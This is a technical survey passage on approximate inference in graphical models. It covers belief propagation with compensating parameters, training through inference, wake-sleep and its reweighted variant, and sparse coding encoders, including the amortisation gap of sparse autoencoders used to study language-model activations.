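So before any new observation arrives, approximate inference on the wrong parameters gives exactly what exact inference would give on the right ones.

The trained system must reconstruct a new sample from a noisy observation of it. The observation adds a term γ to the node parameters, so accuracy now depends on how close τ(θ̂ + γ) is to µ(θ* + γ). Wainwright proves that if the approximation is stable, meaning that a small change in the parameters changes the marginals at most proportionately, this difference grows at most in proportion to the size of γ. The cancellation therefore stays nearly intact when the observation is faint. It matters little when the observation is very clear, because the prediction then depends mostly on the observation and hardly on the model.

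In between, the wrong parameters can give worse answers than the right ones. In the triangle, suppose an observation establishes that node 3 is on. This cuts the loop, so belief propagation becomes exact. With r = 3, it gives node 1 the correct probability of being on, 5/6, but with r = 5 it gives 13/14.

Wainwright tested this on a grid of 64 nodes whose neighbours tended to agree, using tree-reweighted belief propagation, a variant that discounts each edge to correct for counting evidence repeatedly around loops. A parameter α set the clarity of the observations, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect copy. The baseline was the mean squared error of the best possible predictor, which uses the true parameters and exact marginals. For α up to about 0.40, tree-reweighted inference came closer to this baseline with the fitted parameters than with the true ones. Above 0.40, the true parameters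 did slightly better.

The choice of approximation mattered more. When neighbours influenced each other only weakly, ordinary belief propagation did slightly better than the reweighted version, and both lost less than 1% relative to the benchmark. When the influence was strong, ordinary belief propagation lost as much as 50%, more than a model that ignored the edges, even though its parameters had been fitted using the same approximation. The reweighted method remained stable throughout. Wainwright attributes the failure of ordinary belief propagation to the appearance of several fixed points, which are sets of messages that further updates leave unchanged.

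Compensation can also be impossible, because ordinary belief propagation cannot produce some marginals with any parameters. Heinemann and Globerson's paper and *Learning unbelievable probabilities* (2011) both show this. The reweighted method doesn't have this limit as long as every labelling has nonzero probability. Its surrogate likelihood then has exactly one best set of parameters, and with those parameters the method matches the marginals exactly.

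### Back-propagating through inference

Matching marginals cancels the error for questions asked without evidence, but most systems are built to answer questions with evidence. Stoyanov, Ropson and Eisner (2011), in *Empirical Risk Minimization of Graphical Model Parameters Given Approximate Inference*, proposed minimising the average training loss of the "entire imperfect system". This approach, whole-system training, treats approximate inference as part of the system and uses the parameters that make the final output most accurate.

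The method treats the system as a neural network. It runs belief propagation for a fixed number of steps and treats the messages at each step as a layer, with all layers sharing the same parameters. The last messages give approximate marginals. A decoder turns these into an answer, for example by taking the most probable label at each node, and the task's loss compares that answer with the correct one. A backward pass then uses the chain rule to find how the loss depends on the marginals, then on the last messages, then on the messages one step earlier, and so on back to the parameters. The whole procedure takes about twice as long as running the system forwards.

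This gradient is exact for the system as it runs. Unlike the perceptron's update, it does not require inference to find the best labelling, so a small enough step along it always reduces the system's training loss.

Stoyanov and Eisner (2012), in *Minimum-Risk Training of Approximate CRF-Based NLP Systems*, dealt with two difficulties. The first is that the most probable label changes abruptly as the parameters change, so choosing it gives no useful derivative. During training they instead picked labels at random, each with probability proportional to its marginal raised to the tenth power. A label with a marginal of 0.6 is then chosen over one with 0.4 about 98% of the time, and the choice probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. The second difficulty is that the loss has many local minima, so they began with a few iterations on the approximate likelihood, which is smoother, and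 then moved gradually to the task loss.

On a range of synthetic problems, Stoyanov, Ropson and Eisner found that training the approximate system as a whole gave significantly lower test loss than approximate likelihood training, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Gains on real tasks have been smaller.

### Votes, seminars and parse trees

Stoyanov and Eisner tried the method on three language tasks. The first was to predict how members of the US Congress voted on a bill from what they said in the debate. The model has a variable for each member's vote, evidence from that member's speeches, and an edge wherever one speaker refers to another. The words around each reference indicate agreement or disagreement, and the references create loops in the model. The second task was to extract the speaker, place and times from seminar announcements, with edges between repeated capitalised words so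 that a name tends to get the same label each time. The third was to assign several topics to a document, with an edge between every pair of topics.

The experiments used two kinds of belief propagation. Sum-product estimates the probability of each label, while max-product looks for the single most probable labelling. The table gives accuracy for the votes, and for the other tasks it gives F-scores, which combine precision and recall. Each row covers one task and prediction method, and each column of figures covers one training method.

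| Task | Prediction | Approximate likelihood | Softmax-margin | Whole system, max-product | Whole system, sum-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | max-product | 78.2 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| Votes | sum-product | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 84.5 |
| Seminars | max-product | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Seminars | sum-product | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Topics | max-product | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.7 |
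| Topics | sum-product | 84.0 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

The best earlier result on the votes, from a method with exact inference, was 71.2. A loopy model trained on the approximate likelihood added 7 points, and whole-system training added almost 7 more. Softmax-margin training, which uses the task loss but treats inference as exact, gained less than a point. So most of the improvement from whole-system training on the votes came from training through the inference and decoding steps, not from the task loss alone. The gains over likelihood training were smaller on the other two tasks. They were between one and two points on seminars, and less than a point and only marginally significant on topics.

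Gormley, Dredze and Eisner (2015), in *Approximation-Aware Dependency Parsing by Belief Propagation*, applied the idea to a parser that finds a parent for each word. Their model has an on-off variable for every possible link between a word and a parent, and a factor that rules out any set of links that does not form a tree. Further factors score pairs of links, such as those joining a word to its parent and grandparent, and make the graph loopy. With grandparent factors, exact inference takes time proportional to the fourth power of the sentence length, whereas a few steps of belief propagation take time proportional to its cube.

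The obvious loss, the number of words with the wrong parent, was hard to optimise even after smoothing, and on its own it produced worse parsers than likelihood training. A simpler objective, the sum of squared differences between belief propagation's probability for each link and the correct value of 1 or 0, worked better. Training with this objective leaves out the decoder but still back-propagates through the inference.

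On English, a parser with grandparent factors trained by likelihood reached 91.62% accuracy with exact inference and 91.25% with four steps of belief propagation. Training through the four steps raised the 91.25% to 91.63%, so the faster, approximate parser became as accurate as the exact one. This new objective made almost no difference when inference was exact (91.66%), which suggests that nearly all of the gain came from compensating for the approximation. With a richer model that also scored siblings, two steps of belief propagation under the new objective did at least as well as likelihood training with any number of steps from one to eight.

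The results across 19 languages were more mixed. The method helped most when inference was crude: the average gain for the richer model was 0.68 points with one step of belief propagation, 0.41 with two, 0.19 with four and 0.31 with eight. Most of the gain at eight steps came from Czech, which improved by 4.42 points. Accuracy rose in ten languages and fell in nine, and without Czech the average gain would have been under 0.1.

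### Training on predicted marginals

Domke independently developed much the same idea for images, where a model labels every pixel and each pixel has an edge to each of its neighbours. The loss is the sum over pixels of −log µ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the correct label for pixel i and µ(xᵢ) is the probability that approximate inference gives that label.

Domke (2010), in *Implicit Differentiation by Perturbation*, found a way to get the gradient without unrolling anything. Run inference once and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the marginals. Then move the parameters a small distance r along g, run inference again, and take the difference:

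gradient with respect to θ ≈ [ µ(θ + r g) − µ(θ) ] / r

A finite difference like this measures how all the marginals respond when the parameters move in one direction, but training requires the response of the loss to each parameter separately. The two are equal because the response of marginal i to parameter j equals the response of marginal j to parameter i. Both are the same second derivative of the approximate log normalising constant. The method therefore works with any inference algorithm of this type, without changes to its code.

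Both this method and full back-propagation run inference to convergence, which can be slow. *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (Domke, 2013) introduced truncated fitting, which stops inference after a set number of updates and differentiates the marginals it has reached. In a trial on 100 images, the methods that ran inference to convergence got stuck at poor solutions if the convergence test was loose, while truncated fitting did far better.

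The table gives the percentage of test pixels labelled incorrectly. All results use tree-reweighted inference. The surrogate likelihood is Wainwright's kind of matched fit, and the version for the outdoor scenes also handles unlabelled pixels.

| Images | Updates | Surrogate likelihood | Predicted marginals | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white, heavy noise | to convergence | 14.3 | 12.6 | 42.4 |
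| Horses | 10 | 41.6 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Horses | 40 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Outdoor scenes, eight classes | 5 | 87.7 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Outdoor scenes, eight classes | 20 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 29.9 |

With few updates, the surrogate likelihood diverges. With no updates, for example, the marginals stay at their starting values whatever the parameters are, so the approximate log-likelihood is linear in the parameters and an optimiser can increase it without limit. Training on predicted marginals avoids this problem because the loss measures the accuracy of the marginals that inference returns, and five updates were nearly as good as twenty.

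With enough updates, the gains were 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, but they disappeared on easy problems. With light noise, both methods mislabelled 3.0% of pixels. Domke attributes the differences partly to errors in the model itself, separate from errors in inference. To separate the two causes, he fitted chain-shaped models, on which inference is exact, to data he had shifted along the chain so that the model no longer fitted. The likelihood did as well as the other losses on unshifted data and deteriorated faster as the shift grew. So some of the benefit in the table would probably remain even if inference were exact.

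### Letting the computation define the model

In all of these systems, a graphical model still determines the computation, and training only tunes that computation. Bengio's proposal to train a system directly on its final output goes further, because the computation then defines the model and there is no separate posterior to approximate.

Bengio discusses autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input from an internal code, as an example of this approach. An autoencoder computes the code directly from an observation, so inference takes one pass regardless of the number of layers. It can still describe a probability distribution. A denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise added to an observation, and the difference between its output and its input estimates the slope of the log-density of the data, which can be used to draw samples. This interpretation involves no latent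 variables.

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) presented an intermediate case in *Multi-Prediction Deep Boltzmann Machines*. A deep Boltzmann machine has several layers of hidden on-off units, with connections between neighbouring layers. Its usual approximate inference method is mean field, which treats the units as independent and repeatedly updates each one's probability given the current probabilities of the others. Earlier training methods either produced models that classified poorly or required training the layers one at a time first.

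Their method hides some of the inputs, runs mean-field updates to predict them from the rest, and trains on the accuracy of the predictions. Repeating this with different inputs hidden gives a family of recurrent networks, one for each pattern of hidden inputs, all with the same parameters. One can also view the result as a single probabilistic model trained on a variational approximation to the generalised pseudolikelihood, an objective that adds up the log-probabilities of groups of variables given all the others. The method needed no layer-by-layer stage and beat the standard machine at classification, classification with missing inputs, and mean-field prediction. Training had tuned the mean-field computation directly, so success at mean-field prediction is weak evidence of how the model would behave under another inference method.

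### The price of giving up the separation

Training the whole system gives up much of the benefit of keeping the model separate from the inference algorithm. In the triangle, the best edge strength under belief propagation is 5 for predicting how often two nodes agree and 3 for predicting one node from another, whereas a traditional fit gives one model for both questions. Training on one question gives parameters that suit that question, and how badly they suit the other is unknown until the system is tested on it. The multi-prediction machine avoids some of this problem by training on many questions at once, but it has to divide its capacity among them. Networks that learn to predict directly, without a graphical model, face the same choice between training on one question and training on many.

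The parameters also can no longer be read as estimates of true values. Someone who fitted the triangle with belief propagation and read off the edge strength would conclude that the variables influence each other much more than they do. Domke replies that "no 'true' parameters exist" for a model that only approximates its subject. This is convincing for his images, because photographs of horses don't arise from neighbouring pixels influencing one another. It is much less convincing when someone wants to know the parameter itself, such as the strength of a real interaction.

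Training the whole system also makes faults harder to trace. If the inference algorithm and exact enumeration give different results on a small case, that is no longer evidence of a fault, because the parameters may depend on the difference.

Finally, changing the inference method after training can make results worse. Stoyanov and Eisner's vote predictor, trained for max-product, fell from 85.1% to 80.1% when they ran it with sum-product, losing most of its advantage over likelihood training. On the other two tasks a mismatch lowered the score by at most 0.6 points, so the parameters do not always depend so closely on the method. Even a better method can do harm. On the triangle with r = 5, exact inference gives a 93% probability that two nodes agree, while belief propagation gave the true figure, 83%. Anyone who upgrades the inference in such a system has to train the parameters again.

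## Wake-sleep: learning inference from the model's own samples

In the systems described so far, people wrote the inference algorithm, and training could only adjust the model's parameters to suit it. The Helmholtz machine, which Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel introduced in 1995, has a second network that learns to do the inference. That same year, Hinton, Dayan, Frey and Neal published the wake-sleep algorithm, which trains both networks. Bengio treats wake-sleep as an early case of learned approximate inference.

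### A network for each direction

The generative model is a stack of layers of on-off units, and it produces an observation from the top layer down. Each unit in the top layer turns on at random with its own probability. Each unit in the next layer then turns on with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the units above it, and so on until the bottom layer, which holds the observation, such as the pixels of an image. The layers above the bottom one are the latent variables.

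The inference network runs upwards through the same units with its own weights. It samples the units in each layer independently given the layer below, so a layer of n units needs only n probabilities, instead of the 2ⁿ − 1 that an unrestricted distribution would need. A single upward pass gives a sample of all the latent variables.

In the wake phase, the inference network takes a real observation and fills in the hidden units. The algorithm then treats these values as if someone had observed them, as the M-step of EM does, and changes each generative weight by

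learning rate × state of the upper unit × (state of the lower unit − its predicted probability)

If the upper and lower units are both on, and the model gave the lower unit a 0.3 probability of being on, the weight between them rises by 0.7 times the learning rate. On average, this update raises the variational bound with the inference network held fixed.

In the sleep phase, the generative model runs from the top layer down and produces an invented observation. The hidden values that caused it are known, so they can serve as labels. The inference weights change by the same rule with the layers swapped, which makes the network more likely to recover those causes.

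Each weight update uses only the states of the two units the weight joins and one predicted probability, so no error signal travels back through the layers. Training the inference network on the bound was possible in principle, but wake-sleep's inventors noted that the gradient estimate gets noisier as the network grows.

### Why no single objective improves

Each phase has its own objective, and the two do not fit together:

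- wake phase: change θ to raise the average of log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)) over real observations
- sleep phase: change φ to lower the average of KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x)) over the model's own samples

The sleep phase minimizes a KL divergence in the reverse order from the one in the variational bound, and it uses the model's samples instead of the data. Before training, those samples look nothing like the data. A sleep phase can therefore lower the bound, unlike the E-step of EM, and no other quantity is sure to improve in both phases.

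In his lecture *The wake-sleep algorithm*, Hinton called the unrealistic samples wasteful but "not a big problem". He considered the wrong gradient much more serious, because it leads the network to average incompatible explanations.

### Two causes of one event

The lecture slides from *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, show the averaging with a house that jumps when a truck hits it or an earthquake strikes. Suppose, using rounder numbers than theirs, that each cause independently has probability 0.01 and the house jumps exactly when at least one occurs. It then jumps with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Given a jump, each cause has probability 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.503.

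The two causes are now strongly dependent, since ruling out a truck proves that there was an earthquake. The inference network cannot represent this. The sleep phase teaches it the correct probability for each cause separately, and it multiplies them:

| Given that the house jumped | True posterior | Inference network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0 | 0.247 |
| Truck only | 0.497 | 0.250 |
| Earthquake only | 0.497 | 0.250 |
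| Both | 0.005 | 0.253 |

Half of the network's probability falls on combinations that are impossible or very unlikely.

The next wake phase makes the model worse. Suppose that the model can learn how often each cause occurs and how often the house jumps without either, that it starts with the right values (0.01, 0.01 and 0), and that each phase runs to completion. The network fills in "neither" for a quarter of the real jumps, so the wake phase raises the probability of a jump without either cause from 0 to 0.005. In the model, the house now jumps 2.48% of the time, a quarter too often.

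The next sleep phase trains the network on this altered model, so the network attributes fewer jumps to either cause. After five rounds, each cause has probability 0.0057 and an uncaused jump has probability 0.0103. With more rounds, the model drifts slowly towards one with no trucks or earthquakes, in which the house jumps by itself 1.99% of the time. That model predicts the frequency of jumps perfectly and its posterior is easy to represent, but it no longer explains why the house jumps.

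Training on the bound instead uses the reverse KL, under which the best independent distribution gives one cause, say the truck, a probability close to 1. This leaves a gap of about 0.69 nats in the bound but never produces an impossible combination. The model then loses the earthquake and keeps the truck, which it gives a probability close to 0.02. Hinton and colleagues say that it is much better to pick one explanation like this.

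This example exaggerates the drift because its single yes-or-no observation cannot distinguish the causes. If trucks also left dents in the wall, the data would counteract the drift.

"The Wake-Sleep Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks" acknowledges that the independence assumption is a serious restriction, but argues that it is not fatal because the wake phase favours models whose posteriors are nearly independent. This is a form of co-adaptation, which the paper presents as a benefit.

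### The early tests

The first test of wake-sleep used 4 × 4 images of bars. Each image had either vertical or horizontal bars, and each of the four possible bars was present or absent at random. After two million examples, the KL divergence between the model and the true distribution was 0.10 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats), and the inference gap was 0.08 bits. The model had learned a nearly correct explanation of the images, in which the latent variables were nearly independent under the posterior.

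They also trained a separate model for each of the ten handwritten digits and classified each new image by which model gave it the shortest code. This misclassified 4.8% of the images, compared with 6.7% for nearest-neighbour classification and at least 5.6% for an ordinary supervised network, even with the network's settings tuned on the test data.

*Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* (Frey, Hinton and Dayan) makes a broader comparison. Two of the competing methods, mean field and Gibbs sampling, use the same kind of generative model but infer the hidden units differently. Mean field also assumes independence, but raises the bound separately for each observation. Gibbs sampling resamples each hidden unit in turn, which gives exact posterior samples if it runs for long enough. The table shows the average number of bits needed to encode a test example, so lower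 is better. For models with several hidden units, this number is the negative of a bound or an approximation to one. The entropy is the lowest average that any model could reach.

| Source of the data | Entropy | Wake-sleep | Mean field | Gibbs sampling | Mixture model | No latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 20 clusters | 36.5 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| Belief network, one hidden layer | 63.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
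| Belief network, four hidden layers | unknown | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| Random field | 19.2 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Ten separate random fields | 36.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 49.6 | 38.2 |
| Digits | unknown | 39.1 | 39.5 | not run | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Pairs of digits | unknown | 80.4 | 80.7 | not run | 92.7 | 72.9 |

Wake-sleep was never more than half a bit worse than mean field, which optimises the bound directly, so on these tasks its two mismatches did little harm beyond that of the independence assumption. It was also much faster, taking 2 to 8 hours, compared with 38 to 104 for mean field and 131 to 251 for Gibbs sampling.

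Its worst result was on the mixture data, where exactly one of 20 causes is active in each example, a rule that Frey and colleagues say the machine could not learn. This case resembles the truck and the earthquake, but the inference network is probably not the main cause of the failure, because Gibbs sampling does not assume independence and did even worse. The generative model has trouble expressing "exactly one", and Frey and colleagues suggest building such groups of units into it. On the digits, a model without latent variables, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, beat all the others.

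### Reweighted wake-sleep

The wake phase trains the generative model on whatever latent values the inference network proposes, even if the model assigns them zero probability. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, correct this by drawing K proposals for each observation and weighting each by p(x, z)/q(z | x), as in the standard estimate of the log-likelihood. They divide the weights by their sum and update the generative model with the weighted average of the gradients of log p(x, z). With K = 1, the normalized weight is always 1, so the update is the same as in the original wake phase. As K grows, the average approaches the exact gradient of the log-likelihood.

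In the house example, "neither" has weight 0 because the model cannot produce a jump that way. "Truck only" has weight 0.0099/0.25, or about 0.04, a hundred times the weight of "both". An impossible proposal then affects the model only if every proposal is impossible, which happens about one time in a thousand with five samples.

The same weights allow a wake-phase update for the inference network, which trains it on real observations and still uses the forward KL. Using images of handwritten digits and a model with three hidden layers, Bornschein and Bengio compared ways of updating the network. The sleep update alone gave a log-likelihood of −93.4 nats, the wake update alone −92.8, and both together −91.9. Leaving the inference network untrained gave −171.4, so using either update mattered far more than the choice between them.

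The next table gives their negative log-likelihoods in nats on the same images, and lower is again better. Figures in brackets come from the variational bound, so they can only overstate the true value. The method trained on the bound, neural variational inference and learning (NVIL), uses an extra network to reduce gradient noise.

| Hidden layers | Trained on the bound (NVIL) | Wake-sleep | Reweighted, independent units | Reweighted, dependent units |
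|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | (113.1) | 116.3 (120.7) | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| 200, 200 | (99.8) | 106.9 (109.4) | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| 200, 200, 200 | (96.7) | 101.3 (104.4) | 90.1 | 88.9 |

Original wake-sleep did clearly worse than training on the bound. With one layer, NVIL's true negative log-likelihood is at most 113.1 nats and wake-sleep's is 116.3, so the models themselves differ, not just their inference gaps. Reweighting with five samples improved on wake-sleep by 11.2 to 13.5 nats. Its lead over NVIL is harder to judge because nobody measured NVIL's inference gap. That gap would have to be at least 10 nats to erase the lead with one layer, whereas wake-sleep's gap was 4.4.

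In the right-hand column, each unit in the inference network depends on the earlier ones instead of being independent, so the network can represent "one cause or the other". The generative model has the same form as before, but improved by 8 nats with one layer and by 1.2 with three. This is direct evidence that the inference network's limits had made the trained model worse. Reweighting did not always help. A strong single-layer model scored 84.18 with it and 84.13 with its original training.

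### Where wake-sleep beats training on the bound

Models that branch on a discrete choice are hard to train on the bound. For example, a model might sample the number of objects in an image and then a position for each. The usual remedy replaces the discrete choice with a blend of the options, but then every branch has to run, and there can be exponentially many.

*Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) compared wake-sleep methods with training on the importance-weighted bound for models of this kind. The bound is the weighted estimate of the log-likelihood from K samples. It gets tighter as K grows, but the signal-to-noise ratio of its gradient for the inference network falls in proportion to 1/√K, so going from 2 samples to 20 cuts that ratio by a factor of about three. In wake-sleep, more samples help both updates.

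One test was a small grammar that generates sentences such as "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". The latent variable is the parse tree, and the model has to learn the probability of each grammar rule. Wake-sleep with the sleep update learned the best rule probabilities and the best inference network, and it improved as K rose from 2 to 20, while the bound-trained inference networks did not. When Le and colleagues used one of those networks to parse the sentence about telescopes, none of its sampled trees produced that sentence. The wake update also did badly because the proposed trees almost never matched the observed sentence, which made the weights useless. The sleep update avoids this problem because it trains on simulated pairs, in which the tree always matches the sentence. Many runs got stuck on endless trees, and on average only four to six in ten finished within the 100-hour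 limit, so the comparison covers only the runs that finished.

On images with up to two digits, the wake update improved steadily with more samples, while the best bound-trained method peaked at ten samples. On belief networks without branching, the bound-trained method learned slightly better models with few samples, and the two methods were practically equal with many.

Le and colleagues found that training on unrealistic samples usually did more harm than the errors in the weights, which is hard to reconcile with Hinton's view that such training is a minor flaw. They showed the effect on a mixture of 20 clusters with known positions and unknown proportions. When the model started with equal proportions, its samples resembled the data and the sleep update did best. When it started with almost all its weight on the early clusters, the sleep update did worst. With two samples, the model gave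 no weight to any cluster after the tenth. The inference network matched the posterior of this wrong model, so it never proposed the missing clusters, and the wake phase never restored them. The inference gap was close to zero throughout. They fixed the problem by using the wake update and drawing a fifth of the proposals uniformly from all the clusters.

They also write that they "have not found any empirical evidence" that lacking a single objective causes problems. This claim is too strong, because they suggest, in discussing their mixture result, that alternating between two objectives makes wake-sleep more prone to losing clusters. In theory, both mismatches disappear at a solution where the model equals the source of the data and the inference network equals the model's posterior. The house example shows what can happen when the network cannot equal the posterior.

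### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses wake-sleep mostly for models with discrete latent variables. *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (2025) applies it to many hidden processes that influence one another. The sleep phase trains a network to propose histories of these processes. The wake phase weights a population of proposals against real data and, to save memory, updates the model with a single history drawn from them.

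In *Weave of Formal Thought*, Bouayad (2026) used the reweighted version of wake-sleep to fine-tune StarCoder2-3B, a language model for code. The latent variables are grammar symbols, such as markers for the start of a statement, which the model may insert between pieces of the program. An inference network determines independently for each symbol whether to keep it. Across ten programming languages, the average cross-entropy on the program text was 11.6% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. On C, it was 14.9% lower.

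Other papers use the idea but change the objective. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between writing a solution and revising a latent vector while the model stays fixed. The two steps resemble the sleep and wake phases, but both raise the same bound. *Towards unsupervised representation learning for quantum data* (2026) traces its learned inference for quantum models back to wake-sleep.

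## Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoders used to study language models

The wake-sleep models had latent variables that were on or off. In sparse coding, the latent variables can take any size, but nearly all of them are zero. The method represents an input x, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually contains more vectors, or elements, than x has entries, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the same x. Sparse coding chooses among them by minimising

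½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the dictionary elements, z is the list of weights (the code), ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and λ is the price of using them. Every element has length 1, since learning could otherwise dodge the penalty by lengthening the elements and shrinking the weights. As in EM, training alternates between finding the best codes for the current D and changing D to reduce the reconstruction error. The objective is −log p(x, z), up to a constant, for a model with Gaussian noise and a prior that favours small weights. The code is therefore the single most probable value of the latent variables, with no measure of uncertainty.

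A standard way to find the code is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← S( z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L )

Each round compares x with its current reconstruction and raises the weights of elements that point towards what is missing. The function S then subtracts λ/L from each weight and replaces any negative result with zero. (This is the version for weights that cannot be negative. L is a constant large enough to keep the steps stable.)

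Suppose the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1), and λ is tiny. If the input is d₁ itself, the right code is (1, 0, 0). With L = 2, the first round gives (0.5, 0.3, 0), because d₂ points partly in the same direction as d₁. The next three rounds give (0.66, 0.30, 0), (0.74, 0.25, 0) and (0.79, 0.20, 0). As the weight on d₁ grows, d₁ accounts for more of the input that had supported d₂, so the weight on d₂ falls towards zero, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

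### Two fast encoders

Running an iterative algorithm on every patch of every image was too slow for most object recognition. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained a network F to predict the code in one pass. F multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a bias, applies a smooth squashing function and rescales each output. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition, adds a penalty for disagreement between the code and the prediction:

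‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − F(x)‖²

For each training input, the algorithm starts z at F(x) and improves it by gradient descent, then takes one gradient step on the dictionary and the network with z fixed. The penalty trains the network to predict the codes, and it also shifts the codes, and through them the dictionary, towards what the network can predict. This co-adaptation is deliberate, and *Representation Learning* (2012) describes the penalty as a kind of regulariser. With α = 0, the method is ordinary sparse coding with a separately trained network. As α grows without limit, z has to equal F(x), which leaves an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1.

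The network was more than 100 times faster than the exact algorithm it was compared with, and over 800 times faster at the sparsity that gave the best recognition. Its codes were rough approximations, with a squared error of about half the variance of the exact codes. A network trained separately to imitate the exact codes had about the same error, so the joint training was probably not the cause.

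Using the network's fast features instead of exact sparse codes did not reduce recognition accuracy. On Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories, a classifier using the fast features reached 53% accuracy with 30 training images per category. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that the fast features beat exact codes of the same sparsity, but they do not count differences within 1% as significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the fast features were no worse. On handwritten digits, their method had the worst reconstruction error of those they compared but the best classification accuracy. One possible reason is that the network's outputs are more stable, since they changed sign less often between successive frames of a video than the exact codes did. Training the network after the dictionary instead of alongside it gave similar recognition accuracy but took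 longer.

A project page at NYU notes that this simple encoder generally doesn't predict sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, therefore built the encoder in the shape of the iterative algorithm. As *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) sets out, the ISTA update can be rewritten as

z ← S( Wₑx + Wₜz ), with Wₑ = Dᵀ/L and Wₜ = I − DᵀD/L

Three rounds of ISTA are equivalent to a three-layer network whose layers share their weights. Learned ISTA trains the matrices Wₑ and Wₜ and the thresholds so that the output after a few rounds is close to the optimal code. Wₜ lets the weight on one element reduce the weight on another, so the network can do some explaining away. A trained version of coordinate descent, a related algorithm, reached the same error as the original with a tenth of the computation. *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and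 applications to object classification* (2012) describes a recognition system that used a fast approximate coder and ran in real time with nearly state-of-the-art accuracy.

*Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) points out that learned ISTA assumes a known dictionary, because its training targets are codes for that dictionary. The encoder's errors therefore never affect the dictionary, but they can if the two are learned together, as in a sparse autoencoder.

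### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study the activations of language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 entries. The working hypothesis is that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each standing for a concept, and that there are many more concepts than entries. If so, a sparse code for the activation would show which concepts are present. The model being trained is the dictionary of directions, while the language model stays fixed, so inference errors can damage only the researchers' account of the language model.

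A standard sparse autoencoder, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), computes

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

where σ is typically a threshold function such as max(0, ·), and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts everything at once to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. One round of ISTA from z = 0 gives max(0, Dᵀx/L − λ/L), which has the same form as this encoder. A sparse autoencoder is thus learned ISTA cut to one round, with the dictionary learned too. It is also very close to predictive sparse decomposition with α at infinity. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that this extreme worked well when the code was about as long as the input, but that a finite α gave better features when the code was much longer. Dictionaries for language models commonly have from 4 to more than 200 times as many elements as the activation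 has entries.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) formally defines a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse inference, with the amortisation gap measured against the best code for the same dictionary. The three-element dictionary shows why an encoder with one linear map and a threshold leaves this gap. For an input (x₁, x₂) with no negative entries and a tiny λ, the optimal weight on d₂ is the smaller of x₁/0.6 and x₂/0.8. The encoder must compute this weight as max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The output must be zero for every multiple of d₁, however large, so w₁ cannot be positive. The same argument for d₃ rules out a positive w₂, and a zero input rules out a positive b. The output is therefore zero for every input, including d₂ itself. A network with one hidden layer can compute the optimal weight, since the smaller of two numbers p and q is p − max(0, p − q).

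O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that an encoder made of a linear map followed by a threshold cannot recover every sparse code. The theorem assumes that N features, at least two of which can be active together, are compressed linearly into M < N dimensions in a way that still allows exact recovery. Before the threshold, the encoder's outputs are a linear function of the features, with rank at most M. When a feature is active alone, its own output must equal its value and every other output must be zero or less. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their contributions add, but output 1 must still equal feature 1's value, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. Applying this to every pair of features gives a diagonal matrix of rank N, which contradicts the limit of M. The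 theorem covers the worst case over all sparse codes, whereas earlier results discussed in the paper show that such encoders can recover most codes drawn at random if their weights start near the true dictionary.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, allow any function in place of the threshold. For on-off features with Gaussian noise, they prove that if a feature's element overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection of the input equals that feature's posterior probability. The result covers most popular designs, but not TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest outputs, because whether a feature is active in them depends on all the other outputs.

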